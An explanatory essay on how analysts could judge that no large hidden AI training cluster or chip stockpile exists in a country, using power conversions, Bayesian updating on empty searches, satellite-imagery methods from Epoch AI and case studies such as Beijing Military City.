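# Inferring the absence of large AI compute buildups from satellite imagery and shipment data

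## What counts as a large AI compute buildup, and who needs to rule one out

Developers train the most capable AI systems on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Chips and power stations are physical things, so one government can try to estimate how much computing capacity another has and where it is. Most of this work looks for chips and facilities that exist. It is harder to conclude that a rival has no large hidden cluster for training AI and no hidden stock of chips that could fill one. Intelligence analysts have long faced the same problem with missiles, weapons laboratories and troops. For AI, they can draw on satellite images, electricity and procurement data, human sources, chip production figures and trade records. Most public material concerns what the United States can know about China, but the same methods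 work in the other direction, and China has much the same reasons to ask about American projects.

### The form of the claim

No search could confirm or refute the sentence "China has no secret AI project", because it gives no size, place or time. If an analyst found a military laboratory with 2,000 AI chips that Beijing never announced, one reader would call the sentence false, another would reply that 2,000 chips are far too few to matter, and neither would be mistaken.

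Evidence can bear on the claim that no cluster or stockpile above size S exists in territory T at date D. A claim of this form is a negative judgement. Once an analyst has specified S, T and D, they can ask how likely a given search would have been to find such a cluster or stockpile. This detection probability will usually differ a great deal between a small S and a large one.

AI chips differ several-fold in speed, so S is measured in the usual unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. Comparing S with known data centres shows whether it is large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits, puts the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.112 million H100e and the fifth largest, a Google site in Pryor, at 637,000. A hidden cluster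 of 100,000 H100e would therefore be about a tenth the size of the largest known site, one of 500,000 would fall outside the top five, and one of 1.5 million would be larger than any site Epoch AI lists.

S can refer to the compute at one site or to the total across sites. Ten hidden sites of 50,000 H100e each are compatible with "no site above 100,000" but add up to 500,000. This matters less if a developer has to train a model in one place. But Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume for the sake of caution that developers will be able to spread training over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case the total is what counts. "One site" also needs a definition. Epoch AI treats buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre if they are close together, with about 10 km as a rule of thumb. Harack and colleagues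 also assume that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. If they are right, an S that rules out a dangerous training run this year may be too high next year.

An analyst has to decide whether to define T by national borders or by who controls the compute. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad, so a claim that mainland China has no large buildup may be true even while a Chinese developer trains a large model in another country.

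D is the latest date the evidence covers, which may be well before the date on the analyst's report. An image from March and trade figures for the previous year cannot rule out that someone filled a hall with servers in September.

### From chips to megawatts

A training site is one or more buildings full of servers, each typically holding eight H100s along with ordinary processors and memory. Training a large model means splitting the arithmetic among thousands of chips, which must continually exchange intermediate results. Fast cables and switches connect the servers for this purpose. Without that network, the servers are much less useful for training, though they can still run finished models. A substation and transformers bring in electricity, and batteries or generators cover interruptions. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which pumps, chillers and fans remove from the building.

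Engineers distinguish the IT power, which the servers and network draw, from the facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts the facility figure 20–50% above the IT figure. For the 96 sites that it covers, the totals are 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. The conversion is then

$$P = N \times w \times k$$

where $P$ is the facility power, $N$ the number of H100e, $w$ the IT power per H100e and $k$ the overhead ratio.

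Dividing Epoch's figure for a site's IT power by its figure for the site's H100e gives a value for $w$. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power for 1.112 million H100e, or 0.85 kilowatts (kW) each. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW for 818,000 H100e, or 1.27 kW each. Multiplying by a $k$ of 1.3 to include overheads gives about 1.1 kW and 1.65 kW per H100e.

| Computing capacity | Facility power at 1.1 kW per H100e (as at Colossus 2) | Facility power at 1.65 kW per H100e (as at New Carlisle) |
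|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 110 MW | 165 MW |
| 500,000 H100e | 550 MW | 825 MW |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1,650 MW | 2,475 MW |

The right-hand column applies to a cluster of actual H100s. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip before cooling.

These numbers are rough. Varying $k$ from 1.2 to 1.5 widens the range for 100,000 H100e to about 100–190 MW. The figures are also capacities, and Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a 110 MW site might average only 66–88 MW. Epoch also estimated both numbers in each division. If it inferred a site's chips partly from its power supply, the ratio partly reflects Epoch's assumptions about the hardware. Still, the order of magnitude seems safe. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e needs the power supply of a large industrial plant, and one of 1.5 million needs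 more power than any AI data centre now on Epoch's list.

The value of $w$ does not stay put. A newer chip may draw more power than an H100, but it also counts as several H100e, and what matters is the ratio. To take invented figures, a chip that does the work of 2.5 H100s on 1.5 times the power needs only 0.6 times as much power per H100e. The two sites above already differ by a third: Colossus 2 has 36% more computing capacity than New Carlisle on 9% less IT power. (Amazon fits its own Trainium chips and SpaceXAI mostly Nvidia's, so the gap reflects different designs and not only age.)

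As the power needed per H100e falls, a search based on electricity use with a fixed megawatt threshold misses more computing capacity. A 100 MW facility holds about 61,000 H100e at New Carlisle's ratio and about 91,000 at that of Colossus 2. If the power per H100e halved again, it would hold about 180,000. An analyst who was satisfied one year that no unexplained 100 MW site existed would later have to lower the threshold to keep the same S. Less efficient chips would have the opposite effect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, an interested party, guessed that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind", in remarks that Reuters reported and The Straits Times carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese chips also need more power for the same work, a hidden cluster built from them would need more electricity than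 the table suggests and be easier to find.

### Clusters, stockpiles and retasking

The table describes a running training cluster, with chips installed in networked servers that have power and cooling. This kind of buildup leaves the most physical traces, and it is what people usually mean by a secret AI project.

A stockpile consists of chips, or chip parts, that someone holds but has not installed. It draws roughly no power whatever its size, so the conversion above does not apply to it. In eight-chip servers, 100,000 H100s make 12,500 machines, which an ordinary warehouse operator could store, and loose chips take up far less room. A stockpile cannot train anything until its owner finds a building with power for it, but that building may already exist as a declared data centre with empty halls. An analyst who has ruled out every hidden cluster above 100,000 H100e has therefore learned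 very little about chips in storage, and a careful judgement gives one S for clusters and another for stockpiles.

Retasking means turning a known data centre from ordinary work to a forbidden or secret training run. Outsiders already know about the building, chips and power supply, and only the computation changes. The claim "No cluster or stockpile above S exists" can therefore be true while a retasked site trains the model that the analyst worries about. Ruling out retasking requires a different claim, about what known sites were doing on date D, and evidence for it is much harder to get from outside. Harack and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their view, a state can use satellites and intelligence operations to learn the broad outlines of another state's investment in compute and power, but it has no reliable access to details of what the other state computes, so monitoring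 without cooperation is of limited use for that purpose.

Ruling out a hidden cluster does not rule out a covert project, meaning a state-backed AI effort that a government hides from other states. Such a project could combine a modest hidden site, some stored chips and commercial computing capacity diverted to it for a few weeks, with no single part above the threshold.

### Who needs the judgement

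Officials who enforce export controls already need to rule out buildups. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, according to Bessent's remarks of 20 November 2026. That week the Commerce Department tightened the rules further with an interim rule that adds scrutiny to processor exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The rule targets Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. For an enforcement officer, T has to include third countries. S is small because diverting even a few thousand chips (moving them from a declared or lawful buyer to an undeclared or forbidden one) is a violation. Chips that China makes itself do not count.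 Bessent also spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. But orders would also be weak if buyers were getting better chips unlawfully, so weak orders alone cannot support a negative judgement.

A US-China agreement to limit AI development would need such judgements far more, but the two governments are nowhere near one, and nothing they have agreed so far requires either side to count the other's chips. At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent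 described the aims as sharing good practice in testing models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November, also expected it that month. Both were published before the planned round, so they don't establish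 whether it took place.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, wants the US-China AI safety talks to produce some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), who report his view in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think this would turn a technical exchange into an arms-control negotiation, for which the two countries lack the trust. They would also keep export controls out of the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to another obstacle: neither government has an institution that combines the expertise to evaluate advanced models with the authority to act on the results. It predicts a layered process over at least one to two years rather than a single treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China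 AI safety talks*, calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A negotiated limit on compute with its own inspectors therefore looks some years away at best. Until then, both governments must rely on what they can observe without the other's help.

States that rely on deterrence need to rule out large buildups even without an agreement. The best-known deterrence scheme is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under it, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation is meant to restrain everyone. The threat only works against projects that rivals can see. If Washington cannot exclude a hidden Chinese cluster, or Beijing a hidden American one, each has reason to fear that the other is already past the point where sabotage would help.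 Here S can be high, since only a project big enough to shift the balance of power matters, and it makes no difference who manufactured the chips. D is the demanding requirement, because a state that means to stop a training run has to know about it before the run ends, whereas an export-control officer can still use proof that a shipment was diverted last year.

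## When failing to find something is evidence that it is not there

Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent if the search would probably have found it. If you look around a kitchen and see neither a horse nor ants, you have excellent evidence that there is no horse but poor evidence that there are no ants. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is correct when "no evidence" means that nobody looked. If it were always true, no government could conclude that a rival has no hidden cluster, because an accurate search for something that isn't there can only come back empty.

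### What an empty search does to a probability

Suppose an analyst starts with a prior probability $p$ that a hidden cluster exists, meaning how likely they thought it was before the search. The search has a detection probability $d$, the chance that it would have found the cluster if there was one. Assume for now that it never raises a false alarm. It can then come up empty in two ways. Either the cluster exists and the search missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or there is no cluster, which has probability $1-p$. The two add up to $1-pd$, so the probability that the cluster exists after an empty search is

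$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a cluster exists even though a search found nothing. If the prior probability of a cluster is 10% and a search has an 80% chance of detecting one that exists, then out of 1,000 cases, 100 have a cluster, and the search finds 80 and misses 20. The other 900 have no cluster, so 920 searches find nothing. In 20 of those 920, or 2.2%, a cluster exists.

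| Prior probability | Detection probability | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 / 920 = 2.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 70 / 970 = 7.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 100 / 600 = 16.7% |

With a prior of 10%, the good search lowers the probability of a buildup by more than three quarters, while the poor one lowers it by little more than a quarter. An official who hears only "we searched and found nothing" can't tell which kind of search was done. Any reassurance from the poor search's 7.2% comes mostly from the prior, because the analyst would have said 10% without searching at all.

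If a search with an 80% chance of detecting a cluster finds nothing, an official who started with a 10% probability that the cluster exists should lower it to 2.2%, and one who started at 50% should lower it to 16.7%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, because an empty search multiplies the odds that the cluster exists by $1-d$, where $d$ is the detection probability. Here that factor is one fifth, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45, and odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 5. Two officials who disagree about Beijing's intentions can therefore agree about how good the search was and still disagree about whether there is a cluster. The more suspicious official also needs a much better search to be satisfied. Getting from 10% down to 5% takes a detection probability of about 53%, whereas getting from 50% down to 5% takes about 95%.

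Real searches raise false alarms, for instance when an analyst mistakes a cold-storage warehouse for a data centre, and this slightly weakens the evidence from an empty result. If the search would wrongly flag something in 10% of the cases where there is no cluster, the 2.2% becomes 2.4%. A search is worthless only if it raises the alarm equally often with and without a cluster. Analysts can usually remove many false alarms by looking again.

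### How philosophers treat the saying

Sober (2009), in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, tests the saying using the Law of Likelihood, which doesn't require a prior. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first hypothesis made the observation more probable. His main example is fossils. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then by the Law of Likelihood, failing to find one is evidence that they don't. That evidence may be extremely weak, though, since few animals leave fossils and people have found only some of those.

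Sober measures the strength of evidence by how probable a result is if a cluster exists, divided by how probable it is if none does. By this measure, finding a cluster can be much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose a search has a 1% chance of finding a hidden cluster and never raises a false alarm. A find would prove that the cluster exists, but an empty result would lower the odds of its existence by only 1%. So the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly false whenever the chance of detection, $d$, is above zero, but close enough to true in practice when $d$ is tiny.

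He also discusses a fishing example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes a lake with a net that cannot hold fish shorter than ten inches. They catch only longer fish, but this is no evidence that the lake has no shorter ones. An analyst who compiles a list of Chinese data centres from company announcements will likewise find only announced sites, which is no evidence that China has no unannounced ones.

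Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have that expectation but still appeal to absences. He thinks such appeals are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a theory to what one should observe. This seems right as advice on what to do after a weak search. An analyst who found no hidden cluster can investigate whether it would need a grid connection, or whether its builders could get chips without leaving records. But these questions don't make the original search stronger evidence. If $d$ was 10%, the search itself lowers a prior of 10% only to 9.1%, however useful the follow-up questions are.

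### Detection probability has to be measured

The probability that a search detects a cluster depends on the cluster's size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search of a whole country would find a running cluster of 500,000 H100e 90% of the time, one of 100,000 60% of the time, and one of 20,000 10% of the time. If the prior probability that a cluster exists is 10% for each size, finding nothing lowers it to 1.1%, 4.3% and 9.1%, respectively. The detection threshold, the smallest buildup that a method finds with a stated probability, is 500,000 H100e at 90% and 100,000 at 60%, so a quoted threshold needs to include its probability.

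The chance of finding a site also depends on where and when the analyst looked. If the analyst searched only half the country and had an 80% chance of detecting a site in that half, the chance for the whole country is 40%, assuming the site was equally likely to be in either half. The chance is lower if the builders knew which half the analyst was watching. An early observation can be better than a late one, because earthworks are visible during digging but may be hidden once the building has a roof.

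Analysts can guess $d$, but a guess gives other people little reason to accept the conclusion. They can measure it by running the same search on sites whose location is already known and counting how many it finds. One possible list of sites is in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, which maps AI data centres in China and counts over 250 built or announced. The report was not designed to test a search method, so an analyst would first have to remove the unbuilt sites and sort the rest by size and date. The people running the search must not have seen the list or used the announcements behind it, because the result would then partly reflect what they had read rather than how well the search works.

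Suppose 50 sites remain and the search finds 40. The estimate of $d$ is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. An empty search would then lower a prior of 50% to somewhere between 10% and 25%. If the search finds 8 of 10 sites, the interval is about 49% to 94%. Samples will often be small for the largest sizes, because few sites anywhere have 500,000 H100e or more. An analyst could add American sites to the sample if the search works about equally well in both countries.

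A worse problem is that sites are on such lists because someone could find them. Their owners wanted customers or investors and had no reason to disguise the buildings. A government hiding a cluster will choose its location and design to evade the search, and if it knows how the search works, it can practise evading it on its own open sites. So the hit rate on known sites is closer to an upper limit on $d$ for a hidden one. If the measured rate is 80% but the true rate for a hidden site is 30%, the analyst who started at 10% will report 2.2% instead of 7.2%.

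It also becomes less useful to repeat the search. Suppose there is an even chance that a hidden cluster, if it exists, is only lightly disguised, so that each search has an 80% chance of finding it, and an even chance that it is well disguised, so that each search has a 10% chance. The first search then has an overall detection probability of 45%. If it comes up empty, any cluster that does exist is now 82% likely to be of the well-disguised sort, and a second search has only a 23% chance of finding it. From a prior of 10%, two empty searches leave 4.5%. An analyst who treated both as independent 80% searches would report 0.4%, about ten times too low. (Different kinds of source can fail together for the same reason, which matters when analysts combine them.)

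Better tests take more work. The analyst can run the search on facilities that a government once tried to hide and that outsiders later discovered by other means. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because these facilities were also eventually found. A separate team with full knowledge of the search method can plan a concealed site in detail and estimate which traces would remain. A government can go further and test whether its analysts can find its own secret facilities using only the kinds of data they have on the rival.

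### Where the prior comes from

The rule takes $p$ as given, but informed people disagree about it. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning. Webster (2025), however, in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. He adds that China is building fewer AI data centres than the United States and that many of them reportedly stand unused. He also mentions Julian Gewirtz's view that China may be covertly committed to getting AGI first.

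This dispute is mostly about how much Beijing wants AGI, but a hidden cluster also requires a decision to build in secret and enough chips. For illustration, put the chance that Beijing gives AGI this priority at 50%, the chance that it would then build in secret rather than through its companies at 40%, and the chance that it could gather enough chips for a cluster above S at 50%. Multiplying these gives a prior of 10%. A reader whom Jamestown Foundation convinces completely would raise the first number to 100% and the prior to 20%. A search with an 80% chance of finding such a cluster would cut that to 4.8% if it found nothing. Much of Jamestown Foundation's evidence also concerns public programmes, such as an AGI institute in Beijing that the city government and a ministry openly support, and a published State Council plan. These programmes are good evidence that AGI is a priority but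 only weak evidence that Beijing would build in secret.

The prior probability that a hidden cluster exists should not already reflect the result of the search. An analyst who sets a low prior because no defector has described a hidden cluster, and then lowers the estimate further because there are no such reports, has counted the same fact twice.

### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies write up such results under rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns probability ranges to phrases that express likelihood: "almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95–99%. The scale excludes 0% and 100%, so even the strongest negative judgement leaves some chance that the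 thing exists.

Confidence, unlike likelihood, concerns the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

The three worked examples show why a negative judgement needs both a likelihood term and a confidence level. The first result, 2.2%, is "almost no chance". The other two, 7.2% and 16.7%, both count as "very unlikely", although the 7.2% came mainly from a low prior and the 16.7% from a good search that lowered a high prior. If the low prior was a hunch, little evidence supports the judgement, and readers can't tell this from the likelihood term. A proper write-up might read: "It is very unlikely that a cluster above 100,000 H100e was running in mainland China on 1 March. We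 have low confidence in this judgement, because our search finds only 30% of comparable known sites."

An analyst can choose the confidence level by varying the inputs and seeing how much the answer changes. With a prior of 10%, the result varies only modestly, from 7.2% when $d$ is 30% to 2.2% when $d$ is 80%. With a prior of 50%, the same uncertainty about $d$ gives anything from 16.7% to 41%, so the analyst should claim little confidence in any single figure in that range.

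Agencies have not applied confidence levels uniformly. According to the National Intelligence University, all of them emphasized the quality of sourcing most, but only some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. The potential for deception is the main difficulty in judging whether a hidden cluster exists, so an agency that leaves it out will report higher confidence on the same evidence. Likelihood words also vary outside the directive, so it is safer to give the probability as a number. For example, a contributor to The Cipher Brief proposes a scale on which "possible" means 30–50%, a range that ODNI would split between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance".

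### The Beijing Military City argument

A huge complex that outside experts call Beijing Military City is under construction about 30 km southwest of the Chinese capital. In January 2025 the Financial Times, citing American intelligence officials, reported that it could become the world's largest military command centre. According to Asia Times, guards kept the paper's reporters away, and a local shopkeeper told them it was a military area.

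Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the complex might also hide a data centre campus for training AGI. The post circulates as a copy on a GitHub page, which refers readers to an original publication without naming it. It most likely first appeared in The China-Russia Report, a Substack newsletter Webster edits that occasionally covers AI. He had already suggested the idea in a single clause of his 1 August 2025 article. The post also mentions his appearance on War on the Rocks' podcast *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025), released on 14 August, so it probably dates from mid-August or later.

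His reasons are that the site is huge and heavily guarded, shows signs of underground construction, has room to expand, and is near a lake that could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. A military purpose would explain the guards. He also argues that training works better on one big campus than on scattered sites. Based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, he grants that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. But he adds that if the Communist Party were running a covert AGI programme, "it would seek to conceal any evidence".

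If a suggested buildup is said to be perfectly concealed, no search can refute it. The chance of detection, $d$, is then zero, so finding nothing leaves the prior probability unchanged, and the case for the buildup rests entirely on whatever made it plausible before the search. Finding nothing never raises the probability above the prior. Analysts have made the mistake of treating a lack of evidence as support before, notably over Iraq's weapons.

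The site's size, guards and tunnels are fairly weak evidence of a hidden data centre, because they are about equally likely if it is a wartime command centre with nothing else inside. Dennis Wilder, formerly the CIA's head of China analysis, told the Financial Times that images show deep excavations for bunkers that would protect the leadership in a nuclear war and replace a Cold War complex in the Western Hills. Many other Chinese military sites are also big and closed to visitors. If there is a 10% chance of a hidden cluster somewhere and twenty sites could plausibly house it, each site has a 0.5% chance on average.

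Still, Webster only says "may", and he is right that a covert programme would try to hide. But that doesn't mean it would succeed completely, and he says himself that the lake would mask the heat only to a degree. If concealment is likely, it is reasonable to use a lower $d$, and how much lower depends on what the builders would have to hide.

The suggestion is testable only if it specifies a size, a place and a date, for example that the complex will hold a running cluster of at least 100,000 H100e by the end of 2027. Such a cluster would have consequences that a command centre alone probably would not. It would need deliveries of thousands of servers and 110–165 MW of power from a large grid connection or on-site generators. If its waste heat went into the lake, the lake might stay open when others nearby freeze. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should similarly name the indicators that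 would change a judgement and explain what follows if a key assumption proves wrong.

Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين* (2026) compared satellite images from January 2023, which show villages and farmland, with images from May 2026, which show large concrete buildings on a site of about 7.4 square kilometres. Between January and April 2026, workers were still roofing some of the central blocks, and by 1 April there were noticeably fewer cranes. Images like these reveal little about what is underground, but outsiders can use them to follow the surface works from month to month and could look for a substation or cooling plant.

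Someone can always defend the suggestion after an empty search by adding another layer of concealment, such as a power plant inside the tunnels, but the added layer also makes the suggestion less likely from the start. Suppose a site with a grid connection has a prior probability of 5% and an 80% chance of being detected if it exists, while a site with its own hidden power plant has a prior of 0.5% and a 10% chance of being detected. The combined probability is 5.5% before the search and 1.5% after an empty one, and the site with the hidden power plant accounts for a little under a third of that 1.5%.

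## What satellite images can and cannot rule out

The buildings, substation and cooling equipment of a running 100,000 H100e cluster are large enough to see in satellite images. An analyst who knows where such a site is can usually estimate its power to within a factor of 1.4. But to rule out a hidden cluster, an analyst must be able to find sites that nobody has mentioned. Most published studies are of known sites, and success at measuring those is poor evidence that anyone could find an unknown one.

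### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers get from a lead to an estimate of the chips at a site. The lead is usually a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in a commercial database. For example, they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. When a visual search fails, they look for an address in documents such as building permits.

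They then put together a series of dated images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent pictures in which each pixel covers about 10 metres, which is enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. To identify equipment, the researchers need images with pixels of 30 cm or less. A data hall can have the same flat roof as a warehouse, but a modern AI data centre also has cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. (In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, so that only the cables show.)

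Cooling equipment is the best guide to a site's power, since its capacity has to match the heat. Epoch's researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The IT power is then

$$P_{IT} = \frac{n \times c}{o}$$

where $n$ is the number of cooling units, $c$ the predicted capacity of each, and $o$ a correction for the heat that comes from lighting and power supplies and not from the servers. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states how much water the towers can handle, which converts to about 212 MW.

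The researchers never observe the chips directly. Sometimes the owner has disclosed their type and number. Otherwise, the researchers guess the type from the owner and the opening date, using estimates of which companies bought which chips and assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and convert the result to H100e.

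The same procedure works in China, though there are fewer documents to check it against. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony. Much of the work is judging when a building starts to run. In March 2026 one hall had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour rose from them, so the researchers did not count the hall as running at full capacity. In May they did, because cars were parked outside and some of the fans showed coloured smears, which moving blades leave because satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. By August three halls were running, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e.

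Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports how Epoch checked its Horinger figures. The cooling equipment on four halls, one of them not yet running, came to 286 MW, compared with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. These figures agree fairly well, and all three are based on equipment visible from above. The number of chips is less certain, because Epoch took the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales and multiplied each hall's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger area. If the racks were full, the same halls would hold about 107,000 H100 equivalents.

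### How far off the estimates can be

According to product specifications, a cooling unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors so far have been smaller. In two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of some other reference figure. That range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same reference data after finding larger errors. They estimate an 80% chance that any given figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

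Misidentifying equipment causes worse errors. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Underestimating capacity is a bigger concern for an analyst trying to rule out a buildup. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as servers draw more power in the same space, but for now a hall without visible cooling may still contain AI chips.

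Images can still help rule out AI use at a single known site. At Horinger, builders cleared three zones at the same time, and Epoch excludes one of them because its cooling equipment is too light for AI work. How firm such a conclusion is depends on the size of the cluster being ruled out. Suppose an unexplained hall has visible cooling for 50 MW of IT power. If it used 0.85 to 1.27 kW per H100e, like the two American sites compared earlier, it would hold 39,000 to 59,000 H100e. If its true cooling capacity were twice the estimate, it could hold up to 118,000. An analyst could then call a cluster of 100,000 H100e unlikely but could not exclude it from the cooling alone, though the size of the substation might settle the question.

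### Images against company statements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what ordinary optical images reveal beyond company announcements. Its author also worked on Epoch's catalogue, so the two sources are not fully independent. The first of the paper's two case studies is a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each.

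Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the previous day supports this. A press release on 21 April 2025 said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The company originally promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for the initial phase, which fits the images much better.

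The other case is Colossus, xAI's first large site in Memphis. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image showing an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. A later image showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the author inferred another 150 MW, which matches what the utility said it would supply. Epoch's cooling model gave a much wider range for the site, roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

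Images of Colossus also revealed more gas turbines than the permits allowed. The permits available to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. A satellite could also have photographed them. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines it was allowed by then.

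In both cases the analyst knew where to look and had a specific claim to test. The earliest Ajman image shows how different the problem is without that information. Taken in May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, it shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units between a power station and a housing development. Someone who already knows about the data centre can recognise this as its beginning, but an analyst searching the Emirates for unannounced data centres would have had little reason to examine the site.

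### How much of the world's compute Epoch has found

Epoch AI's catalogue covered 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States when it launched in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. These held an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, so the catalogue left out about 85%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the 15% figure correctly, but TechSpot reported it as the share held by hidden data centres.

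The 15% can serve as a rough guide to how much the catalogue could rule out in 2025. If someone started with a 10% probability that a hidden cluster existed and took 15% as the detection probability, finding no such cluster in the catalogue would lower their estimate only slightly, to 8.6% under the updating rule.

Coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44% across 86 sites in mid-September 2026, and the estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. If the detection probability is 46%, finding nothing would lower the 10% prior to 5.7%. The ends of the interval would lower it to 7.2% and 2.3%, so it is uncertain how much an empty result should reduce the probability.

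Coverage is a poor measure of detection probability, however. Epoch AI's researchers focused mostly on the largest sites that began operating in 2024 or later rather than searching the whole world, and the low coverage figure from 2025 probably reflected how many sites they had studied by then. A very large site that nobody tried to hide probably has a much better than 46% chance of being in the catalogue, since such sites attract more reporting. The chance is lower for a small site. Epoch AI notes that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

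Even the current figure is probably far too high for a site that a government wants to hide, because Epoch's leads come mostly from announcements, news and databases. The coverage estimate also compares the catalogue with known chip sales. Chips made or bought without Epoch's knowledge appear in neither, so the share could stay at 46% however many there were.

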